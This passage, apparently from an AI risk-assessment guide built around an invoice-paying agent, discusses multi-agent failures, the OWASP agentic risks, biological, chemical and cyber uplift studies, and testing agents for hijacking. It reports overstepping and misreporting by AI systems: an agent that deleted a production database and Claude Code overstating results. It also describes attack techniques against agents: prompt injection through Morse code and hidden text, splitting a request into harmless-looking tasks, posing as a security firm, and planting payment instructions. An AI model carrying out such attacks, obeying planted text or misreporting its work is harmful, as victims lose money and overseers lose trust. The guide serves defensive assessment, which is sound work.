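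To find such shortcuts before an agent does, an assessor can write the goal in one sentence and ask colleagues how they would cheat to meet it. The invoice agent's goal is to pay approved invoices by the due date. It could do this by changing the due dates in the supplier records, or by paying every invoice on arrival without comparing it with the order. The manufacturer can then add both to the list of things the agent must not do.

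Some cases are hard to classify. Information Age's *Gone in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups, apparently while trying to resolve a technical error. The deletion may have been a mistaken repair or a deliberate shortcut. The agent later produced a confession that it had "violated every principle" it was given, but such a confession can be plausible without accurately explaining the cause, so investigators should rely on the logs.

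### Harms that need more than one agent

The manufacturer has only one agent, but some of its suppliers use agents to answer email, so the manufacturer is part of a multi-agent system that no single company can inspect. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) introduces research for the Australian AI Safety Institute on this situation, where an organisation's agents deal with those of its partners, suppliers and customers.

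When agents pass a guess to one another, it can end up being treated as fact. Suppose the invoice agent cannot tell whether a blurred total is €1,250 or €12,500, so it emails the supplier to ask if €12,500 is right. The supplier's agent can't find the order but replies that the figure is correct. The invoice agent then records the total as "confirmed by supplier", and a clerk who checks the record sees no sign that it was a guess. Sotiropoulos gives a larger example from cyber defence, in which one agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack and other agents accept its alert and shut down parts of the network, causing an outage.

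Misplaced trust between agents can also cost money. In May 2026 an attacker took 3 billion crypto tokens from a wallet assigned to Grok. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that the attacker posted a message in Morse code, that Grok decoded it into a public instruction to a trading bot called Bankrbot, and that Bankrbot treated Grok's text as an order and sent the tokens. TodayOnChain values them at about $155,000 to $200,000 and says that most of the funds were reportedly returned. Decoding Morse code is harmless, and a trading bot is supposed to carry out orders, so separate tests of Grok and Bankrbot could have missed the danger.

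Repeated delegation can remove the limits on a task. Suppose the manufacturer lets its agent create helpers, and tells it to clear the overdue invoices but never pay an unverified account. If the agent tells a helper only to "clear the overdue invoices", the helper never receives the restriction. Delegation can also spread access. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, a handoff gives a less privileged agent a powerful credential, and an attacker gets that agent to delete a private code repository.

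Delegation can also create loops. If the manufacturer's agent and a supplier's agent each reply one minute after receiving the other's email, they will exchange 1,440 emails a day without settling anything.

An assessor can look for these problems by following one task through every handoff and recording which instructions, credentials and uncertainties each agent passed on and which it left out.

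### The OWASP list

OWASP (2025) published its list of the ten most critical security risks for agents on 9 December 2025, after working with more than 100 experts. The table pairs each entry with the nearest Five Eyes category. The pairings are approximate, since neither document supplies them.

| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | Nearest Five Eyes category |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent tries to achieve | Behaviour |
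| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Behaviour |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with access it should not have | Privilege |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone has tampered with a tool or model from outside | Design and configuration, or structure |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent runs unsafe code | Structure |
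| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information in the agent's notes affects later work | No close match |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents | Structure |
| 8. Cascading failures | One error spreads through several agents | Structure |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads someone to approve a harmful action | Behaviour, in part |
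| 10. Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose, with or without an attacker | Behaviour or structure |

The OWASP list is better for finding particular hazards, and the Five Eyes guidance recommends it for that. But the list has no entry for accountability, so an assessor who uses it alone may not ask whether anyone could reconstruct how a bad payment happened. In the guidance, "rogue agent" mainly means an agent that an attacker has compromised, whereas OWASP also includes agents that go wrong by themselves.

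Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that its ten entries "are not theoretical risks", but their announcement names an incident for only six. The other four are identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and exploitation of human trust. These four still belong on an assessor's list, but their place in the top ten is not evidence that they happen often.

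### What a security view leaves out

An agent can treat people unfairly even when nobody is attacking it and every permission is set correctly. Suppose the invoice agent first pays the suppliers who send the most insistent reminders. Small firms that don't like to complain would wait longest, even though each payment goes to the right account for the right amount. OWASP's ten entries do not cover this. The Five Eyes guidance briefly mentions bias as something that several agents can amplify and that operators should monitor.

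A security assessment also concentrates on the organisation that runs the system, so it can leave out bystanders. In David C's example, the hidden text in the CV deceives the recruiter, but it may also deprive an honest applicant of an interview. In the gym case, better checks in the booking system would protect other customers in future but would not restore the stranger's place on the waiting list. ASD partly recognised the problem and recommended human review, particularly where an agent may deal with other users.

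The "people affected" row of the system's description is a good place to start looking for these harms. For each group, the assessor asks how the agent could harm them while doing its job exactly as intended. An impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 can then examine the answers in more detail.

### Questions to ask of each tool

The assessor should answer these questions separately for each tool the agent can use. The answers here cover the invoice agent's access to the bank's payment service.

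| Question | Answer for the payment service |
|---|---|
| What is the worst the agent could do with it? | Pay a fraudster €500,000, then do the same with the next invoice |
| Who can influence how the agent uses it? | Anyone who can email the mailbox |
| Could those people use the tool themselves? | No, so the agent could become a confused deputy |
| When does the software check the agent's permission? | Unknown; the manufacturer has to ask the bank whether it checks every payment |
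| Could the tool's replies contain instructions? | Yes, if they include payment references that other people wrote |
| Which shortcut would meet the goal unacceptably? | Splitting a large bill to stay under a limit |
| What happens if the agent fails to use it? | A supplier may be unable to pay its staff |
| Who could it hurt besides the user? | Suppliers, their employees and anyone whose payment goes elsewhere |
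| Which other agents act on the result? | A supplier's agent may release goods when it reads that the manufacturer has paid |
| Can anyone undo the action? | No, though a quick call to the bank may stop some payments |
| Does the log show who prompted the action? | No, it shows only the agent's account and not the email behind the payment |

After going through the tools one by one, the assessor should repeat the first question for each pair, such as the accounting software and the payment service.

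## Assessing severe misuse: biological and chemical weapons, and cyber attack

An AI system could help someone poison a city or shut down a hospital's computers. In biology and chemistry, the system mostly gives advice, and a person still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. Assessors therefore need to know how much better people do with the system's help. In a cyber attack, an agent can do the work itself by sending commands to computers, so assessors can run it on a practice network and see how far it gets.

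Few organisations can run either test. The manufacturer has to ask its model's developer for the results, but it can learn to read them critically.

### How these harms differ from a narrow system's

Someone attempting severe misuse will adapt when a model refuses a request, by rewording it, splitting it into innocent-looking parts or trying another company's model. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that chatbots sometimes gave out sensitive information after users used known tricks to get round the safeguards. Tests based on known tricks are a poor guide to how well safeguards will withstand new ones.

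The losses are also rare and very large, so they are hard to estimate from experience. The lender can count its wrongly low scores every quarter. But suppose a system adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. That averages 100 deaths a year, but ten years of records would almost certainly show none. The records would probably also show none if the chance were 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the risk.

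Nobody can undo the worst damage from severe misuse. A company may be able to restore its files from a backup after a cyber attack, but nobody can recall a contagious virus. Monitoring after release catches many of a narrow system's mistakes, but it comes too late to prevent this kind of damage, so the assessor depends on tests that developers run before release.

Some of those test results have to stay secret, because publishing the questions and answers from a weapons test could help an attacker and would let developers train their models on the answers. So outsiders often have to judge a developer's conclusion without seeing what the model wrote.

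Severe misuse does not require an AI system to malfunction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse as competence-based. A developer cannot easily remove the dangerous knowledge, because the same knowledge is useful in medicine. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity, says that information for making a biological weapon also helps scientists make an antidote or a vaccine (*One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*, The Irish Times, 2026).

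### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the AI system than with the other means available, including the internet. If testers compared people who had a chatbot with people who had nothing, they would credit the chatbot with facts that anyone could find through a search engine.

In a good study, researchers randomly assign half the volunteers to use the AI system and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders judge the results without knowing who had access to the AI. If 15 of 100 people succeed with the system and 10 of 100 succeed without it, the ratio is 1.5 and the difference is five percentage points. An assessor needs both numbers, because a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 is a threefold uplift but still leaves 997 of every 1,000 people failing.

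The choice of volunteers and task affects the results. A biologist can spot bad advice that a history student would follow, and answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. The results also depend on whether researchers switch off the model's safeguards. Tests without safeguards measure what the model can do, while tests with them measure what an ordinary user can get out of it, at least until somebody finds a way around them.

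### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether chatbots help novices do this kind of laboratory work. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

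The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy and not known to cause disease. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions. The models used in the study had no safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous exchanges.

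The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the chatbot group took about six days less. Even that difference in success rates was of borderline statistical significance.

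The main result is fragile because so few people finished all three tasks that one or two lucky participants can change which group is ahead. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains that the chance of completing all three is the product of the chances for each. Someone with a 40% chance at each of three unrelated tasks has only a 6.4% chance of completing them all.

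Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. Based on the actual success rate in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

To get more from the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model gave an estimate that chatbots multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could manage a task with the internet alone, 28% would manage it with a chatbot at the central estimate, with a range of 15% to 52% across the interval. The result is therefore compatible with chatbots hindering novices or helping them enough to worry biosecurity officials. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial had produced too few successes, so it deserves less weight than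 the comparison they had registered in advance.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It cannot exclude a moderate effect, and it does not test anyone's ability to build a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine them into one project. They warn against treating the result as a worst case for the most advanced AI, or for systems connected to automated laboratory equipment. (One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.)

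### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work requires skills people cannot learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which fits that explanation. Another is that the chatbots gave bad advice.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested the second explanation by reading the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. At one stage, participants chose pieces of DNA from a set and then joined them in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the chatbot group as requesting the correct pieces. Only 12 of them later succeeded, so a lack of laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle.

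The notebooks show that many of the 56 had requested extra pieces along with the correct ones, and then used the wrong pieces. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

That 41% may overstate how well the average novice would do, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at everything else. Still, choosing the pieces was a task on paper, and bad advice at that stage made later failure almost certain. Rodriguez and colleagues, from the think tank RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and respond better to badly written questions. The trial is therefore weak evidence that a 2026 model is safe. The finding does not prove that novices would now succeed, because they would still have to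 do the laboratory work.

### Tests at a desk

The uplift looks much larger on tasks that involve no laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices sets of biology questions and computer tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, participants were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). With AI, they also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. About 90% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

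The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. The novices may have asked poor questions, or rejected correct answers because they could not tell good advice from bad. An assessor who measures only the model's score could therefore overestimate what today's novices will achieve with it. Assessors could also underestimate what novices will achieve later if they assume that novices will stay bad at using it.

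SecureBio and others built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical troubleshooting. Each question describes a failed experiment, and the test-taker must identify the likely problem. Many questions include an image, because diagnosing a failed experiment often requires looking at it. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* gives the scores from the test's launch in April 2025, and Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives later ones.

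| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% |
| Novices with AI | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, alone | 37.6% |
| OpenAI's o3, alone | 43.8% |
| The latest models in spring 2026, alone | 55–61% |

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the questions were meant to be impossible to answer with a quick search. A virologist at work can ask a colleague or repeat the experiment, so the low score does not mean that the experts are bad at their jobs. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, worked on the laboratory trial because o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on such questions, but nobody knew whether a novice could turn its answers into working experiments (METR, 2026). The trial suggests that most novices could not do so with the models of that summer.

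Scores reported under the same test name may not be comparable. Hindustan Times describes the test as having 322 questions, whereas *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 279 for the full version. The Beam model's developer left out the 172 questions that need images, so its result covers only 107 questions, or 38% of the total. The report discloses this, but a buyer who saw only the score could miss it. The omission is reasonable for a model that cannot read images, but it excludes most of the relevant test for a model that users will show photographs of their experiments.

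OpenAI has used yet another set, which *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes as 350 unpublished troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, also with images. The average human scored 40%, and every model in the comparison scored higher. A claim that a model is "above the human baseline" could therefore mean above 22% or above 40%, depending on the test.

The laboratory trial offers only weak evidence about whether uploading pictures to a chatbot helps. In the chatbot group, 60% of participants uploaded images, and those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But people may upload more pictures because their cells are dying. Researchers would have to choose at random who may upload images to find out whether it makes a difference. An assessor of a multimodal system could add a third group to an uplift study, so that one group uses the internet,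 one types questions to the system, and one also sends it photographs.

### Anthropic's findings on CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts chemical and biological capabilities into two levels, one of which, CB-1, concerns known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. *CB Threat Models* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, probably reached CB-1. Anthropic also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gives it the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5.

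These findings do not contradict the laboratory trial, because they concern newer models and a different question. Hong and colleagues measured how often novices finished specific tasks, whereas Anthropic decided which models needed stronger protection. A company can sensibly make that decision before anyone has proved that novices will succeed. "Treating it as CB-1" is a precaution and does not prove that undergraduates can now make biological weapons.

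Such a label is useful only if the protections apply wherever the model is used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover contractors' chats for about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached this level because it could not replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy such a weapon. In an outside review, MCNAIR notes that this conclusion depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knows of dates from May 2026. An assessor should ask whether such labour-intensive evaluations can keep up with a company that releases several models a year.

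Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the level used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording appears narrower, since a model could save a team months of work without being able to replace its best scientist. Comparing two "below CB-2" findings therefore requires checking which wording applied to each.

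Expert users deserve more attention than they usually get, because they need less help to become dangerous. In Anthropic's 2026 trials, biologists with PhD-level training wrote better protocols with its models than with the internet alone, scoring 0.64 out of 1 compared with 0.37. Graders judged that even the best protocols were not fully viable. The trials tested only written protocols, so they don't show how much the models would help an expert in the laboratory.

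Other AI tools may help experts more than chatbots can. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on genomes to design 16 working viruses that kill *E. coli* bacteria. These viruses do not infect people, and trained scientists made them. Chatbot tests will not cover such tools, so an organisation that builds one needs to assess it separately, with biologists as the users.

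### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

In the best-known case of chemical terrorism, the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Several biosecurity specialists told The Irish Times that AI could lower the barriers for such a group. A chemical does not multiply and spread as a virus can, so an attacker needs enough of it for everyone they want to hurt. The maximum death toll therefore tends to be lower for chemical attacks than for biological ones, but chemical attacks may require less skill.

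There is less published evidence on AI and chemical weapons than on AI and biology, but one result is particularly relevant to agents. SOFX quotes a February 2026 report in which Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse when operating a computer through its screen. In tests, this included "knowingly supporting, in small ways, efforts toward chemical weapon development". This is another sign that safe behaviour in text may not carry over to tools. Testers should therefore repeat their refusal tests with every tool the product includes.

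University of Cambridge research published in July found that Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools for tasks including designing explosive devices, according to The Irish Times. This is serious, but it does not show that the tools could have helped them make a chemical weapon such as sarin.

Public assessments cover radiological and nuclear weapons in less detail than biological and chemical ones. Anthropic's CB levels leave them out, and Chin discusses CBRN weapons but models only the biological route in detail. The scarcest ingredient of a nuclear weapon is fissile material, which governments guard and no chatbot can supply. A radiological device is simpler, but its maker still needs a radioactive source. An assessor who has no test results for these weapons should write "not assessed" rather than "low".

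### How much does AI add?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say that their chatbots' answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm, according to SFist. But Jasper Götting of SecureBio argues in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting all the information in one answer is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman found that a chatbot volunteered steps he had not thought to ask about.

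Uplift studies can test the objection that "it's all online" because the comparison group has the internet. Search engines were a poor substitute for AI in the desk study, but did about as well on the main measure in the laboratory trial. The objection is therefore a weak defence for a model that writes plans, but a stronger one for the mid-2025 models as laboratory assistants.

Sceptics also argue that the hard part is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* traces laboratory skill to hands-on mentorship, which reading can't replace. Researchers at the University of Cambridge call the move from design to physical work "a significant pinch point", though they add that AI's usefulness varies with the stage and with what a group can already do. The case of Aum Shinrikyo supports the sceptics' argument. The cult made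 sarin, but it failed to make biological weapons despite having money, trained scientists and years to try.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think the barrier posed by tacit skill is overrated. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb, and argue that models can put the elements of such technical work into words. One successful bomb-maker is weak evidence about viruses, especially as nobody has counted the people who tried and gave up. The laboratory trial is better evidence for their view, because 55% of the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet, a task that is supposed to depend on tacit skill. Far fewer managed the later tasks, so practical skill is a real barrier, but more so at some steps than at others.

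Getting materials and equipment is another obstacle. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* lists access to facilities among the reasons that biological attacks are rare, though it accepts that AI can help with planning and coordination. The trial does not measure how much this obstacle matters, because the researchers provided everything the participants needed.

The risk also depends on motive. David Manheim, who founded a group that studies large-scale risks, remarks in Transformer that most people do not want to commit terrorism. Second Thoughts adds that AI's help with planning makes bombings easier too, so an attacker may well choose a bomb. But very few attackers would be needed. WDBO reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic found users attempting research that could have led to biological weapons. That description could include research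 with an innocent purpose, but it suggests that some people do make such requests.

For now, the desk studies justify restricting a capable model's answers on the most dangerous topics, but the laboratory trial casts doubt on predictions of an imminent wave of amateur attacks. Nobody can say much about what novices could do with 2026 models until researchers repeat the trial with those models. AI agents could also change the risk by operating laboratory equipment. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* stated in October that there was no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself or doing unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent.

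### Cyber attack, where the agent does the work

Two of the sceptics' objections are much weaker for cyber attack. The attacker needs no laboratory or pathogen, and the skill is mainly reading text and writing commands, which language models do well. The objection that the information is already available is also weaker, because a user doesn't need to learn a published technique if an agent carries it out.

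The best-known case involves GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. In a November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the company said the group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, while the agent carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work.

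The group bypassed Claude's safeguards by breaking the attack into tasks that looked harmless separately and by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests. These tactics are hard to detect with a safeguard that checks one request at a time. The agent overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

Outsiders could not confirm much of this. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other organisations look for the same attackers. The company had the logs, but it also sells AI for cyber defence and benefits if customers think they need it. Its account is credible evidence that an agent can do most of the work in a real campaign. The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and assessors should cite it as such.

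Controlled tests are easier to interpret. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours. A long exercise like this tests more than a set of short puzzles does, because the agent must keep track of what it has found and recover when a step fails.

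| Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* adds that the first Mythos version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. In 3 of 10 attempts, the later version also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before. AISI concludes that updating an existing model can noticeably change its abilities, which is another reason to record the exact version.

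Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If the two Mythos versions were equally good, the later one would still get at least six of their nine combined successes by chance almost one time in five. The later version's success on the second range makes a real improvement more likely than these figures alone suggest.

Even the lower rate is useful to an attacker. An agent that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. On a real network, the attempts would not be independent, because a failed one might alert the defenders. This is one reason AISI limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems to which the attacker already has access. A well-run bank does not fit that description, but many small firms do, perhaps including some of the manufacturer's suppliers.

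According to The Decoder, the latest models have become too capable for AISI's test environment and departed sharply from earlier trends, which makes forecasts unreliable. Once a model regularly completes a range, AISI would need a larger or better-defended network to measure how much better the next model is. The ranges also test only what an agent can do when someone tells it to attack, so testers need different tests to find out whether it would attack without being told.

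### What to ask the model's developer

The manufacturer does not need to run a virology trial before using its invoice agent to pay suppliers, because the agent adds little to anyone's ability to make a weapon if outsiders can reach the model only by sending invoices. The developer's cyber test results still matter to the manufacturer, because a model that can take over a practice network could do more damage if a planted instruction hijacked it. The results also show what attackers using similar models could do to the manufacturer's network.

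| Question | An answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Which version did you test? | An earlier one, with no retest after the update |
| Did testers switch off the safeguards? | No, and they counted refusals as a lack of ability |
| What did the comparison group have? | No internet access |
| Did the test include images? | No, although the product reads them |
| Did anyone do physical laboratory work? | No, but the developer claims to know how novices would do in a laboratory |
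| Which tools did the agent have? | Fewer than customers get |
| How many people or attempts were there? | Ten, with no estimate of the uncertainty |
| Who judged the results? | Only the developer's staff, using criteria they will not describe |
| Which kinds of weapon did you leave out? | None, but the developer has no results for some of them |

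## Testing systems that act

The manufacturer has to test the invoice agent with the tools, permissions and data listed in its description. It also has to decide how hard to attack the agent and how many runs are enough, and make sure the test doesn't hurt anyone.

### Simulated and real surroundings

In a simulation, the manufacturer can connect the agent to a copy of the accounting software and to a fake payment service that records each payment without moving any money. Testers can then let the agent pay a fraudster €500,000 and watch what it does next.

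A simulation always leaves out some of the real system's behavior. For example, a simulated payment service may confirm every payment at once, while a real bank sometimes fails to reply, and an agent that gets no reply may pay again. Testers should therefore make the simulated service sometimes reply late, give a wrong reply, or fail to reply.

In the next stage, the agent can read each day's real invoices and propose what to pay, while clerks make the payments as before. This tests how the agent handles real creases and coffee stains, but not what it does after one of its own payments bounces. To test that, the manufacturer has to let the agent make a few small payments while a clerk watches.

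At every stage, testers should look for the result in the bank and supplier records, not in the agent's own summary.

### Single steps and whole tasks

A single-step test might give the agent a doctored invoice and check whether the agent changes the supplier's bank details. A whole-task test runs from when the emailed invoice arrives until the payment is received. Testing single steps is easier and shows where a fault is, but small errors add up over a task. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time, with no later step correcting an earlier one, completes only about 90% of tasks correctly.

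Attackers can also spread an attack over several steps. One email might get the agent to record that a supplier is changing banks, and a second, a week later, might supply the new account number. The agent could pass a test of either email alone and still fail when it receives both.

SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports tests of 15 models with single-message attacks and attacks spread over a conversation. The success rate in conversations was higher than in single messages for GPT-5.4 (24.7% versus 2.7%) but lower for Amazon's Nova Micro (30.9% versus 64.9%), so testers cannot apply a standard correction to single-message results. Cisco tested the models as chatbots, without an agent's tools, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents.

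### NIST's hijacking study

The best-known early test of agent hijacking is a January 2025 experiment by NIST's AI centre, described in CAISI's *Technical Blog*. The agents used an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and worked in AgentDojo, a public test with four simulated settings: office work, travel, Slack messages and banking. In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task and came across an attacker's instruction planted in the data it read. It counted as hijacked if it completed the attacker's task.

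The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff then worked with red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from the UK's AISI to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

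Both tests used the same agent, so a supplier that has tried only published attacks on its product may have measured a figure closer to the 11% than the 81%.

CAISI also examined five attacker tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and then demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely between tasks, and the average doesn't measure how much harm each task would cause. Testers of the invoice agent should likewise report "emailed a stranger" and "paid a stranger" separately.

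When CAISI tried each of these attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Testers should therefore use the higher figure to judge the risk from an attacker who can easily try again.

### Hijacking rates in 2026

Newer models are harder to hijack, but participants in a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan hijacked all 13 leading models they attacked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant.

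CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the reverse. A small company that borrows attacks for its own tests therefore learns more from those that have already succeeded against a more resistant model.

In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes them. The table also includes CAISI's figures and two earlier results, one from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and one that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. Only the three July rows come from the same test.

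| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Success within several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 80% within 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, without added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan, July 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
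| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, July 2026 | Not quoted | 20.0% within 15 |

Testers can't reliably calculate the last column from the middle one, so they have to measure the effect of repeated attempts directly. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in 10 attempts and 99% in 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%, probably because attempts almost always fail in some scenarios and soon succeed in others.

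If the invoice agent is as resistant as Opus 5 was on this benchmark, a fraudster who makes 15 attempts has a 2.0% chance of succeeding. With 50 such fraudsters, the manufacturer should expect about one to succeed.

Suppliers often quote an "attack success rate" without saying what it counts. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 browsing the web with improved safeguards, using its own automated attacker, and reported a rate of 1.4%, which is the share of individual attacks that worked. Gray Swan's rate of 63% for the same model comes from a different test and is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works.

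### Each kind of input, alone and combined

Test results for one kind of input may not predict results for another. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding setting. The same model was much easier to hijack on a graphical screen, as the table shows. Even with added safeguards, the attack success rate there was 57.1% within 200 attempts.

The invoice agent reads email text, images and its own saved notes. Testers should plant instructions in each of these alone, in each pair, and in all three, for a total of seven combinations. To test the email and image together, the email could make an ordinary request, such as "please follow the payment note on the invoice", while the image contains a note with a fraudster's account number. A test that includes the saved notes has to run over at least two tasks, because the agent must save the false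 information in one task before it can act on it in a later one.

If the manufacturer can't afford all seven, it should start with email and images together. Outsiders control both of them.

### Thousands of attacks that are really one

A test that finds many attacks can look more thorough than it was. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked a small model across 560 tasks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. Researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. At worst, the new attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the copy trained on the smaller collection in 11.

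This was a small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute this to the tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks, such as telling the agent that its task was already finished. Testers should therefore sort attacks by technique and report how many techniques they tried. A list for the invoice agent might include posing as the finance manager, claiming that a payment is overdue and hiding text in a logo.

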